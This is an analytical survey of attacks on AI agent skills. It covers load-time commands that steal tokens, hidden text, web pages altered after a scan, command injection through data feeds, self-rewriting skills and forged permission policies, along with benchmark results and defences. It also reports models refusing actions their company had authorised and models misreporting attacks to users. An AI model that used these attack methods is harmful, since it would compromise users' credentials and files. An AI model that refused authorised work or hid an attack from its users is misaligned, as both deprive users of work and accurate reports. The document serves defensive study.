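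A check could recognize some of these false alarms without knowing anything about the installer. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library of skills for researchers in which a scanner reported critical problems in 11 skills. Eight of the 11 openly name something like a credential in their header. The library's maintainers had already identified this as a systematic false alarm: a skill reads its own access key and calls its own service. A check could dismiss such a finding by comparing the flagged step with the skill's purpose. The same comparison couldn't show whether the backup is harmful, because backing up documents fits the purpose of a document skill in both firms.

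Asking the user can supply the missing fact if the question is specific. "This skill uploads files. Continue?" would be little use to the lawyer, who may well assume the files go to the firm's own server. A better question would give the address, explain that every edited file goes there, and say that the description "central server" comes only from the skill's author. The user also needs to know the firm's rules, because an employee who clicks "yes" may have no authority to send clients' contracts anywhere.

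An agent may also learn what its user would want from earlier interactions, but a newly installed skill has no such history. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how much history matters with 300 scenarios in which a user authorises one kind of action and the agent later gets a request for a different kind. Without history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these unauthorised requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. When the agents had first seen one to ten legitimate requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%, and the agents still carried out more than nine in ten authorised requests. These tests didn't use skills, but they suggest that installation is a poor time to judge a context-dependent instruction.

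A check can also look up who owns the destination. JFrog's scanner does this with public tools and also considers the domain's reputation. If the engineering firm owns the address, a check that also knows who is installing the skill can approve the skill for that firm and reject it for the law firm. But knowing who owns the address doesn't establish whether the transfer is permitted. The law firm may pay an outside company to store its backups, and the engineering firm may forbid using its own server for a client's confidential drawings. If the server belongs to a large hosting company, the lookup may return that company's name whether or not the customer renting the server is honest.

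The company's policy is the most direct source, because it can state which destinations the company has approved. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian note that if a trusted source correctly tells the agent whether an action is appropriate, the two settings no longer look alike and the theorem doesn't apply. They doubt verification can cover everything, because each form covers only some claims and an attacker can keep inventing new justifications. For a single backup server, though, a short list of approved addresses would be enough. The check would need the list, a reason to believe it is genuine, and a model or program that follows it.

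### Do agents follow a policy when they have one?

Skill-Inject tested the last of these requirements with its 41 context-dependent instructions. The agents used the altered skills for ordinary tasks with no policy, with a policy permitting the action and with a policy forbidding it. For the backup instruction, the permitting policy authorised backups to the central server and gave its exact address. The forbidding policy banned transfers that went to unapproved destinations or lacked proper logging, and required the agent to report them to a security officer. Schmotz and colleagues put the policy in the system prompt for Claude and Gemini and in the AGENTS.md file for Codex, where they thought it would carry the most authority.

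The last column adds the percentage of permitted actions that the agent didn't carry out to the percentage of forbidden actions that it did. An agent that followed the policies perfectly would score 0, because it would carry out every permitted action and no forbidden ones. An agent that ignored the policies would behave the same way under both and score about 100, for the same reason that the two probabilities in the theorem add up to 1.

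| Model | No policy | Action permitted | Action forbidden | Combined failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 57.6% | 74.8% | 45.3% | 70.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6% | 85.6% | 56.8% | 71.2 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7% | 53.2% | 25.9% | 72.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 68.3% | 42.4% | 74.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.7% | 57.6% | 33.1% | 75.5 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7% | 68.3% | 47.5% | 79.2 |
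| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4% | 58.3% | 41.0% | 82.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2% | 21.6% | 6.5% | 84.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.6% | 12.2% | 2.9% | 90.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4% | 30.9% | 24.5% | 93.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6% | 1.4% | 7.2% | 105.8 |

Every agent is much closer to 100 than to 0. Gemini 3 Flash usually did what the policy permitted, but also carried out more than half of what the policy forbade. Opus 4.5 usually avoided forbidden actions, but it almost never carried out permitted ones either. Its percentages correspond to 37, 2 and 10 of 139 test cases, so it was more likely to carry out an action when the policy forbade it than when the policy permitted it. Some of that difference may be chance because the numbers are so small, but the results show no sign that Opus 4.5 used the policy to distinguish the two situations.

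The test is somewhat unfair to the agents. Schmotz and colleagues intended the forbidding policy to remove all doubt, but in the backup example it doesn't name the server. An agent has to work out that "our central server" isn't an approved destination, even though the skill's wording suggests that it is. Both kinds of policy also followed the same introduction, which described the actions below it as necessary even when the policy forbade them. Clearer rules might well have produced better scores. An agent can also fail to carry out a permitted action because it doesn't follow the skill closely, which may partly explain Haiku 4.5's results.

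### Why permission made Opus 4.5 more suspicious

Opus 4.5 carried out 26.6% of the context-dependent instructions when there was no policy and 1.4% when a policy permitted them. In one case, it set up a code repository as the user asked, but refused to run the skill's script for adding a backup destination and told the user that both the script and the policy were malicious. When it screened a document skill with the backup instruction, it counted the policy as evidence against the skill because both referred to the same unfamiliar address.

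The matching address is weak evidence that the permission is real, because a genuine policy authorising the backup and a forged one would both name the same server as the skill. It matters far more whether an attacker could have written the policy. Normally, a company or developer writes the system prompt and outsiders can't change it. But the agent program also copies each skill's description into the system prompt, so a skill's author could put a false permission there, and the model receives only the text, with no indication of who wrote it.

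Schmotz and colleagues suspect that Opus 4.5 gave the policy no more authority than the skill, and took the policy as an attempt to coerce it. They connect this with Anthropic's finding that Opus 4.5 strongly resists harmful requests in its system prompt. The policy's style probably made the model more suspicious, because the heading in capital letters, the warning that some actions might seem ambiguous, and the final order to comply look rather like a prompt injection. The researchers tried several other headings and endings, none of which reliably made Opus 4.5 more willing to comply, but they didn't try to make the policy as innocuous as possible. A plain sentence in a company's usual settings might have worked better.

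The paper describes the Claude models as exceptions in this respect, but its figures only partly support this. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex also carried out fewer instructions when a policy permitted them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out slightly more.

Opus 4.5 had good reason to be wary of permissions, because false ones can be very effective. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave an automated attacker up to 45 attempts per scenario to write an email that would make Claude Sonnet 4.6 send a message its user hadn't authorised. The emails falsely claimed that permission already existed. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the emails it started from. Accepting every claim of permission makes a model easy to fool, but it can't use a real policy if it rejects them all.

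Training against ordinary prompt injection doesn't seem to teach this distinction. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian compared Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with a version trained using the Meta SecAlign method described earlier. When the user had authorised only reading or summarising emails, the original model sent an unauthorised reply in 49.8% or 54.0% of cases, depending on the email's wording, and the trained model did so in 85.1% or 88.2%. In a separate test, neither model obeyed the injected emails, but when asked to flag suspicious ones, the original flagged 89.8% of them and the trained model only 54.6%. This kind of training could therefore make a screening model worse at flagging suspicious instructions.

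### Screening a skill that the company has authorised

Schmotz and colleagues also showed the permitting policy to models that were screening skills before use. They asked the same yes-or-no question as in their main screening test and told the models to take any security policy into account.

| Screening model | Altered skills approved, no policy | Altered skills approved, action permitted |
| --- | --- | --- |
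| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 35.3% | 67.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 17.6% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 16.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 7.4% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.3% | 0.0% |

Opus 4.5 rejected every skill whose questionable step the company had authorised. The engineering firm's staff therefore couldn't install a skill that does what company policy requires unless someone overrode the check. If that happened often, people would get used to overriding the check, even when it was right to reject a skill.

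Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly took the policy into account. This doesn't show that they judged the setting well, because a model that accepts any permission would also do well here. The researchers didn't test screening with a policy that forbids the actions, but when Gemini 3 Pro ran as an agent, it carried out 42.4% of the forbidden actions.

Opus 4.5's refusals may still have been sensible. The model had to answer yes or no, so it couldn't ask whether the policy was genuine. In the backup case, the skill would have uploaded documents without asking, to an address the model couldn't connect to the company. If a harmful installation does 100 times as much damage as a wrongful block, as in the earlier example, even a 2% chance that the permission was forged justifies a "no". A public marketplace would also be right to disregard one company's policy, since the marketplace's verdict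 applies to everyone who might install the skill.

A company could reduce this uncertainty by keeping a list of approved destinations where skill authors can't change it, and having an ordinary program check a skill's addresses against the list. The model would then only have to find the addresses and explain what the skill sends to them. Schmotz and colleagues recommend a broader rule that the agent must have authorisation suited to the context for any action that affects the outside world. This rule would apply both when someone installs a skill and when the agent uses it.

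### Later work on judging skills in context

Later research has mostly given checks more information about the skill, but much less about the person installing it. Holzbauer and colleagues, for example, compared flagged skills with the GitHub projects around them, as described earlier. They treat a scanner's result as an alert rather than a final label, because there is no reliable collection of skills whose true status is known. Their method can show that a strange step makes sense for the project it came from. That result would be misleading at the law firm, because the engineering firm's repository would fully explain the backup.

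Other researchers run the skill and judge it by what it does. *SkillSentry* reports that this approach detects nearly all harmful skills and rarely rejects a harmless one. *Runtime Skill Audit* (2026) describes a method that records the agent's actions during a trial task and assigns one of four verdicts: the agent completed the task harmlessly, it refused a harmful step, it carried out a harmful step, or the result is "uncertain" because the record is incomplete or doesn't support a confident judgement. The method counts a skill as malicious even if the agent refuses the harmful step, which is the right rule for a check at installation.

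A trial run is a good way to detect a misleading description. Guo and colleagues observe that in real malicious skills, an attacker can present stealing credentials as setting up a login, or collecting files as synchronising context. A record of what the agent opened and sent is harder to misrepresent. But a trial of the backup skill would produce the same record for both firms, since both send a document to the server. The evaluator would still need to know whether the firm had approved the transfer.

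To address this more directly, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian propose training models on pairs of scenarios that look alike but differ in what the user has authorised, and having a system outside the model check claims against reliable records. The training might teach a model to tell the engineering firm from the law firm when it has a policy to read, but the model would still need the outside check to know whether the policy was genuine.

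## What can a skill do that no check read at installation?

A check could at least have read the backup instruction. A skill can also do harm through commands that run before the model sees them, files that a check skips or can't interpret, web pages that change after the check, later versions, and files that the skill rewrites. Attackers have used bundled programs and later versions against real users. In November 2026, a public marketplace listed a malicious skill that three scanners had passed.

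Most of the documented cases come from Datadog Security Labs, AIR Security, PromptArmor and Zenity, which sell protection against such attacks and so have a commercial reason to choose alarming examples. A few demonstrations can prove that an attack works but not that it is common. The best success rates come from *SkillHarm*, a benchmark by researchers at Ohio State University, Amazon and Stanford.

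### Commands that run while the skill loads

Claude Code can run commands embedded in SKILL.md before the model receives the text. A legitimate skill for summarising a proposed code change can use this to insert the current change into its own instructions, so the model doesn't have to look for it.

In the leaderboard skill that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised and refused, Datadog Security Labs moved the theft of the user's GitHub token into embedded commands, which Claude Code ran while loading the skill. Opus then said it would not execute the skill, but the token had already been stolen. When the researchers pointed this out, the model acknowledged it and praised the attack. A refusal like this could leave the user worse off than silence, because a user who reads it has no reason to cancel the stolen token.

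A better model wouldn't have prevented the theft, because the model had no part in the decision to run the commands. A check at installation could have prevented it, because the commands are in SKILL.md, where a scanner can find them. Datadog Security Labs gives some simple searches for them, but warns that an attacker can disguise a command so that the searches miss it.

A skill may also load without being installed, which leaves no installation to check. Claude Code loads skills from the project a developer is working on, so someone who downloads a stranger's code and trusts the folder gets any skills inside it. Some may be in subfolders and load only when the developer starts working there. A developer who checks only their personal skills folder would miss all of the project's skills.

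An organisation's administrators can turn off embedded commands by setting `disableSkillShellExecution` to true in Claude Code's managed settings. This applies to personal skills and to skills from projects, plugins and added folders. Legitimate skills lose the feature too, but the model can usually run the same commands itself after reading the skill, with the normal permission checks.

### Programs that came with the skill

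A skill's folder can contain a compiled program, which a language model can't read as it would a script because the program isn't text. On 26 November 2026, AIR reported that since July an attacker had been publishing fake "improved" copies of popular coding skills with a Windows program inside. AIR calls the campaign TrojanPony.

According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), one copy ran the program at installation and another ran it every time the agent used the skill. The program was genuine software with a valid signature, but it loaded the attacker's code from a neighbouring file. That code made Microsoft's antivirus ignore certain folders and installed a trojan, which then downloaded a component for stealing credentials. The copies otherwise worked like the originals, so users had little reason to be suspicious.

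Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that the marketplace skills.sh still listed one of the fake skills on 29 November, with passes from all three of the marketplace's scanning services. A pass doesn't show whether a scanner skipped the program or examined it and found nothing wrong. IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) adds that nobody had ever submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. VirusTotal caught nearly all such malware in MalSkillBench, but it can't scan files that nobody submits.

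AIR counted 487 affected GitHub repositories on 26 November. IT之家 gives the breakdown:

- 413 were surviving copies of the malicious skills.
- 51 offered a fake PC version of the game GTA VI.
- 20 belonged to a legitimate developer whose account the attacker had got into.
- 3 were for fraudulent AI desktop apps.

The total therefore measures how widely the malware was available, not how many computers it infected, and 74 of the repositories weren't copies of the fake skills. A repository's popularity didn't show that it was safe either. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, though AIR suspects the attacker inflated that number.

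Zahn advises users to install skills only from the author's own repository. That would have avoided the fake copies, and AIR found no problem with the originals. The advice protects users less well when someone else has the author's credentials. The attacker used a stolen access token to add the malware to the 20 legitimate repositories, one of which had 3,300 stars.

A marketplace could hold back any skill that contains a compiled program until someone has examined it. Most skills don't even include a script, so this would probably delay few legitimate ones. It wouldn't cover everything that scanners miss, though. VPNCentral's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh* reports that in Trail of Bits' tests, a large amount of padding kept harmful content outside the part of a skill that ClawHub's checks effectively inspected, and Cisco's scanner passed some hidden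 files and compiled code. Scanners should report which files they didn't read, so that nobody assumes the inspection was complete.

### Text that a reviewer can't see

A model can read some instructions that a person can't see. Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* demonstrates this with special characters that don't appear on the screen, so a user could read every line of a skill and still miss the planted instruction. *SkillHarm* includes a similar attack that uses white text on a white page in a PDF.

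Real attackers also hide text in skills, as VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* described in October 2026.

Hidden text is more of a problem for human reviewers than for automated checks. An ordinary program can search a file for invisible characters, and a screening model may receive them as part of its input. But many of the arrangements described earlier send doubtful skills to a person for the final decision. If the screening model flags a line that the reviewer can't see, the reviewer may mistake a correct warning for a false alarm and approve the skill. A warning should therefore show the hidden text and where it is.

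### Instructions on a web page that can change

In June 2026, AIR built a skill called brand-landingpage, which interviewed users about their brand and generated a web page for them. It claimed to use Google's design tool Stitch. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, explains that the skill's instructions told the agent to open an online documentation page and install what it required, and discouraged the agent from bothering the user with the details. AIR, not Google, controlled the page and changed its contents after the skill had passed its checks.

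AIR promoted the skill through a popular marketplace and an Instagram advertisement. The Hacker News (2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried marked the skill safe. The scanners included Cisco's and NVIDIA's (Constantin, 2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*). AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts (The Hacker News, 2026). AIR deliberately made the attack harmless, so it only collected the user's email address.

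Hoppe checked part of this independently, using the skill's file on GitHub and the record of how it got there. The file was still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report, and it contained the instructions and the misleading link but no malicious code. This confirms how the attack worked. The figure of 26,000 agents and the claim that the preparation took less than an hour are AIR's own.

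It is hard to say what the scanners should have flagged. Hoppe notes that an honest author would write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often, since the documentation would be more reliable than the model's memory and most users would rather not deal with the installation. Only the address was wrong, and a reader or model would have to know where Google keeps the documentation for Stitch to notice.

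A check could have looked up who owned the address, as JFrog's scanner does, and compared the owner with the skill's claim that the tool was Google's. This would probably have exposed brand-landingpage. It wouldn't help if the attacker openly published a small tool of their own, with documentation on their own site, and changed the documentation a month later. At installation, the site's owner would match the skill's claim and the documentation would be harmless.

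The agent gets another chance to refuse, because it must read the page before following it. Training against prompt injection should help, since it covers outside material like this page. But the skill has already told the agent to rely on the page, which makes it harder for the agent to treat the page as mere data. AIR's test doesn't settle how often agents would refuse, because giving away an email address is much less alarming than, for example, uploading a folder of private keys.

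### Data that a script turns into commands

In PromptArmor's test, the model didn't need to read the harmful part. The company built a skill that downloaded a feed of market events and turned it into a report. The skill's code deliberately handled one field of the feed unsafely, so that text in the field could run as a command. The field would normally hold the name of an economic sector, such as technology, but the company controlled the feed and could put a command there at any time.

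Anthropic's scanner passed the skill. It could detect only a program that read outside data without cleaning it properly, which is also a common mistake in legitimate code. PromptArmor then ran the skill several times in chats with four Claude models at their default reasoning levels. When the command ran, it uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account.

| Model | Did it run the command? | What happened next |
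| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | It realised what it had done, and a safeguard moved the chat to Opus 4.8. The user got an explanation after the file had gone. |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | It told the user that it had detected the attack and avoided it. |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes | It noticed the attack in its private reasoning but gave the user an ordinary report. |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | It found the command while analysing the data itself. |

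Opus 5 avoided the attack partly by luck. It ran only the skill's code for downloading the feed, then did the analysis without the rest of the code. PromptArmor thinks the attack would probably have succeeded if the flaw had been in the download step. The other three models detected the command only because the report happened to list it near the top. In a different skill, the command might never have entered the model's context, so the model would have been unable to detect or refuse it.

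The network settings didn't stop the upload either. When Claude has network access, by default it can reach only a short list of approved services, but the feed was on one of these and the stolen files left through another.

Blocking every skill with a flaw like this could keep out many legitimate skills. A survey by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), which *SkillHarm* cites, found at least one vulnerability of some kind in 26.1% of public skills. Not all of these would let an outsider run commands, so a narrower rule would block fewer. A reasonable compromise would be to block a skill only when its code both downloads data from a source the user doesn't control and passes the data to something that can run it. Honest authors could then fix the flaw, and attackers would have to find a less conspicuous one.

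### Updates to a skill that people already use

An attacker can also publish a harmless skill, wait until people have installed it, and add the harmful part in a later version. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* (August 2026) reports that Zenity Labs, the research group of a company that sells security for AI agents, found attackers copying existing skills and later adding code to steal credentials. The article reports dozens of dangerous variants with millions of installations, and 1.7 million downloads for a single family.

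These download counts don't measure the number of victims. People may have downloaded a skill before it became malicious and never updated it, and one person or automated system can account for many downloads. PromptArmor also notes that attackers can inflate the counts. But even if only a small share of the 1.7 million downloads came from real people who got the malicious version, the incident would be far bigger than any of the demonstrations.

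Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft removed the skills Zenity reported. Removal stops new installations but doesn't delete the copies users already have, so each user has to find out about the problem and delete the skill.

This kind of attack defeats even a very accurate check, if the check happens only once. A copy of an honest skill is an honest skill until the attacker changes it, so a scanner will flag it only as often as it flags harmless skills in general. As before, let $r$ and $f$ be the shares of malicious and harmless skills that a scanner flags, with $r$ now covering only skills whose harmful part is already present. If attackers add the harmful part later in a share $s$ of malicious skills, the scanner's overall catch rate at installation is

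$$(1-s)\,r + s\,f$$

In the Skill-Inject screening test, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 95.6% of the altered skills and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the clean ones. If half the attackers waited, its catch rate would fall to about 49%. A perfect scanner with the same false-alarm rate would catch only 51%. Nobody knows what share of attackers wait ($s$), but it is likely to rise as scanners improve, since attackers lose little except time by waiting.

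The formula is too pessimistic for skills like AIR's and PromptArmor's, which contained a clue at installation (a misleading address in one, a flaw in the code in the other). It also assumes that nobody reads the new version. A scan of each update would at least include the harmful code.

### A skill that rewrites itself

Scanning each published version of a skill won't catch a change made on the user's computer. *SkillHarm* tests attacks in which a skill behaves normally the first time an agent uses it but quietly rewrites one of its own files. The harm comes in a later session, when the agent loads the rewritten file.

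In 687 of the benchmark's 879 attacks, the harmful part is in the skill's folder from the start and stays the same. In the other 192, it appears only after the skill rewrites itself. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.7, designed the attacks without seeing how the tested agents responded. The attacks range from leaking private data to planting a back door or deleting evidence.

A test of a self-rewriting skill goes as follows:

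1. The agent uses the skill for an ordinary task, such as processing some data. A helper script does its job and changes another of the skill's files as it finishes.
2. The researchers copy the changed skill into a fresh environment with a different task.
3. The agent uses the skill again, this time with the harmful content in it.
4. A program checks whether the intended harm happened, for example whether a private file reached an outside server.

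The table gives the results as percentages. "Success if opened" counts only the runs in which the agent read or ran the poisoned file. "Refused" counts explicit refusals, which GPT-5.4 identified from the record of the run.

| Model | Fixed attack: success | Success if opened | Refused | Self-rewriting attack: success | Success if opened | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3 | 90.7 | 2.8 | 69.3 | 77.4 | 1.0 |
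| GPT-5.5 | 81.4 | 85.6 | 4.6 | 65.6 | 72.7 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8 | 81.7 | 0.6 | 45.8 | 61.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9 | 68.4 | 5.8 | 51.6 | 65.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4 | 62.6 | 25.3 | 51.6 | 70.2 | 2.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 52.0 | 62.9 | 3.2 | 42.4 | 58.8 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 32.8 | 58.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 27.4 | 41.3 | 37.8 | 9.4 | 41.5 | 14.1 |

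Self-rewriting attacks succeeded less often than fixed ones, as expected, since the agent has to run the script in one session and use the changed file in another. The comparison is rough because the self-rewriting attacks involve only 6 skills, 12 pairs of tasks and one method of rewriting, while the fixed attacks cover 71 skills. The researchers also used trial runs with GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 to remove faulty or unconvincing attacks, so the success rates for those two models may be somewhat too high.

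The delay makes refusal much rarer. Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.3% of the fixed attacks but only 2.1% of the self-rewriting ones, and Kimi K2.6 went from 20.0% to 0%. According to the researchers, this happens because neither session reveals the whole attack. In the first, the agent does nothing obviously harmful, and by the second, the harmful instruction is part of an installed skill. Even so, both kinds of attack succeeded against Sonnet 4.6 in about half of all runs.

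### When an attack fails because nobody opened the file

Opus 4.7's success rate of 9.4% for self-rewriting attacks looks like strong resistance, but most of it isn't. If an attack can succeed only when the agent opens the poisoned file, then

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{opened}) \times P(\text{success} \mid \text{opened})$$

Opus 4.7 opened the poisoned file in only about 23% of the runs (9.4% divided by 41.5%), so in the other 77% it had no attack to resist. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 opened the file in about 90% of its runs. Part of the large gap between the two models therefore comes from how often they open the file rather than how well they recognise an attack.

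*SkillHarm* concludes that many apparent attack failures happened because the agent never engaged with the poisoned file. The share of such failures varies widely by model. Against fixed attacks, Opus 4.7 opened the file about two-thirds of the time and refused in 37.8% of all runs, so slightly more than half of the failures were refusals. Gemini 3 Flash almost never refused, and about 60% of the fixed attacks that failed against it did so because it hadn't opened the file.

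The researchers warn that agents may become more vulnerable as they get better at using skills, because a more thorough agent opens more of the files. Comparisons between models should therefore include how often attacks succeed once the agent has opened the file, as well as the overall success rate. For Opus 4.7, the rate for opened files is about 41% for both kinds of attack, which is the lowest in the table but still not safe.

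The user often has no sign that anything went wrong. When a fixed attack succeeded, the agent also completed the user's task correctly 48.1% of the time, averaged over six of the agents. For self-rewriting attacks the figure was 37.9%. Many of the remaining failures would have happened anyway, because the tasks were difficult and most of the agents completed about half of them or fewer even with clean skills. Adding a warning about malicious skills to the system prompt didn't help much. In a test on some of the more successful attacks, they still succeeded more than 70% of the time against nearly every agent.

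### Could a scanner have found these attacks?

In a self-rewriting attack, the file that will be poisoned looks harmless at installation, but the script that will change it is already in the skill's folder. A scanner that could interpret the script could flag it, since few legitimate skills need to rewrite their own instructions. *SkillHarm* ran two scanners on its attacks and counted an attack as detected only if the scanner flagged the planted content, not something else in the skill.

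| Scanner | Fixed attacks caught | Self-rewriting attacks caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.6% | 68.8% |
| Cisco, with GPT-5.5 | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 7.4% | 9.9% |

When Cisco's scanner ran on Opus 4.7, it caught more of the self-rewriting attacks than of the fixed ones, so rewriting can make an attack easier to detect. The same scanner missed nearly all of the self-rewriting attacks when it ran on GPT-5.5. An operator who changed only the scanner's model could lose most of the protection without noticing.

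These catch rates are far below the 92.7% that Cisco's scanner achieved in MalSkillBench with the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. One reason is that they use a stricter count. In MalSkillBench, the scanner also flagged 36.6% of harmless skills, so it may have caught some malicious ones for the wrong reason. Another reason is that the agent designing the *SkillHarm* attacks could test them on a language-model detector and revise them. It did so 3.8 times per attack on average, and 87% of the attacks passed this detector within two attempts.

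## Can better training close the gap, or are other safeguards needed?

Better training could probably close much of the gap for plainly malicious instructions, because a model can recognise ransomware from the text alone. But training can't reveal who owns a server, or stop a program that runs before the model reads anything. Those cases need safeguards that limit what an installed skill can do. Several of these work regardless of how the model classifies the skill, but most also interfere with some legitimate skills.

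### How far apart the positions are

Schmotz and colleagues, who built the Skill-Inject benchmark, argue that neither larger models nor input filters will solve the problem. Whether an instruction does harm depends on the agent's access and its current task, and a filter that reads only the skill lacks this information. They also found that a model's resistance to malicious instructions didn't rise steadily with its size or general ability. They recommend treating every skill as untrusted, giving it only the permissions it needs, and requiring authorisation that takes the context into account for any action that affects the outside world.

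This argument is hard to rebut for context-dependent instructions but weaker for plainly malicious ones. An agent doesn't need a company policy to know that it shouldn't encrypt its user's files for ransom. If it does so anyway, it has overlooked or misunderstood information it already had, and training can improve that. Skill-Inject compared existing models, so it can't show how well a model would do after training on malicious skills.

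Trail of Bits wouldn't rely on any check of a skill's contents. It advises organisations to keep agents that do sensitive work away from public marketplaces, choose skills from a curated collection, fix the version of each skill, and control who can add or change skills. An attacker can write anything in a skill, but becoming a trusted publisher is harder. Someone still has to decide which skills enter the collection, and will want any help a scanner can give. Trail of Bits accepts that better scanners will help a little.

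The best evidence for training comes from the laboratories. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. But the laboratories present training as one defence among several. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that attack success drops to about zero when Anthropic combines the model's training with probes that look for injections and Auto Mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier allows or blocks the agent's actions.

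OpenAI's *Skills* recommends safeguards that don't depend on the model refusing malicious instructions. It advises developers to inspect every skill, treat it as potentially untrusted until they have done so, and require explicit approval before any high-impact action. It also advises them to tie each skill to a specific use in their product and not to let consumers attach any skill they like from an open catalogue. This caution makes sense because OpenAI's platform gives a skill's instructions the same priority as the user's own.

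No one cited here argues for training alone. They disagree about how much protection training and scanning can provide, and therefore how much inconvenience users should accept from other safeguards.

### Is prevention impossible in general?

In July 2026, Schneier on Security called preventing prompt injection "impossible in the general case". A reader objected in the comments that the paper behind this claim was about jailbreaks and didn't prove the claim. CyberScoop reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre similarly thinks nobody can eliminate the problem entirely because it is inherent in how language models work. The centre advises reducing the impact instead (Security Boulevard, *Prompt Injection Can’t Be Fully Mitigated, NCSC Says Reduce Impact Instead*, 2025).

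A proof that no check at installation can be reliable would have to show that an attacker can get a harmful skill past any check that still approves useful skills. The proof has to be limited to such checks because a check that rejects everything stops every attack. It would also have to show that the attacker can find the harmful skill in practice, not just that one exists. A password protects an online bank account, even though a correct guess would open it, because a thief is unlikely to guess correctly.

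In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), Vassilev, of the American standards agency NIST, adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that no fixed set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any set of guardrails, but the proof doesn't establish this. It shows that a certain truth about a prompt's complexity is unprovable, namely that every program that outputs the prompt is longer than some number of bits. A guardrail can block the prompt without proving that. For example, a filter that blocked all prompts could never prove it, yet no attack would get past the filter. Vassilev's practical advice is sound without the theorem. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) summarises it as constant searching for new attacks, constant updates, and priority for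 limiting damage and recovering quickly.

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a narrower result about defences that rewrite prompts before the model reads them. If such a defence leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites, then it also leaves at least one unsafe prompt unchanged. As an invented example, suppose a prompt's danger is a number from 0 to 1 and only prompts below 0.5 are safe. The defence $D$ leaves safe prompts alone, so $D(0.49)=0.49$, $D(0.499)=0.499$, and so on. Continuity then forces $D(0.5)=0.5$, so an unsafe prompt at 0.5 gets through unchanged.

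This proof doesn't apply to a check at installation, because such a check doesn't have to be continuous. It can approve a skill scored 0.499 and reject one scored 0.5. Bhatt and colleagues say their theorem doesn't cover training, blocklists, classifiers that reject inputs, output filters or human review.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) concludes that perfect prevention is impossible while a model processes instructions and data through the same internal representations, with no enforced separation between them. The paper compares this problem to buffer overflows, a software flaw that programmers contained only after decades of partial defences and a move to safer programming languages. A model that strictly separated instructions from data might resist a malicious email very well, but it would gain much less protection against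 a malicious skill, because SKILL.md belongs with the instructions.

The theorem most directly relevant to skills is Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's, which concerns two settings that look identical to the agent. A more capable model still can't tell them apart, but a check that obtains one more fact can. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect ambiguous cases to persist, which is reasonable but unproven. Their extension of the theorem to every available set of verification methods assumes that at least one ambiguous pair remains under each set, which is the point in dispute.

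These proofs therefore allow for a very good check, but they rule out a perfect one that reads only the skill's text, because the right answer sometimes depends on facts outside that text.

### What falling success rates can show

The falling success rates are strong evidence that training helps, but only weak evidence that no working attack remains. If an attack worked in 2.3% of browser scenarios like Anthropic's, a test of 129 scenarios would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of recording no successes. This calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the test, while attackers try to find different ones.

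One system withstood 6,000 attempted attacks, but Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, still wouldn't use it where one successful attack could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through.

A model that resists attacks in one kind of task may also resist them less well in another. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

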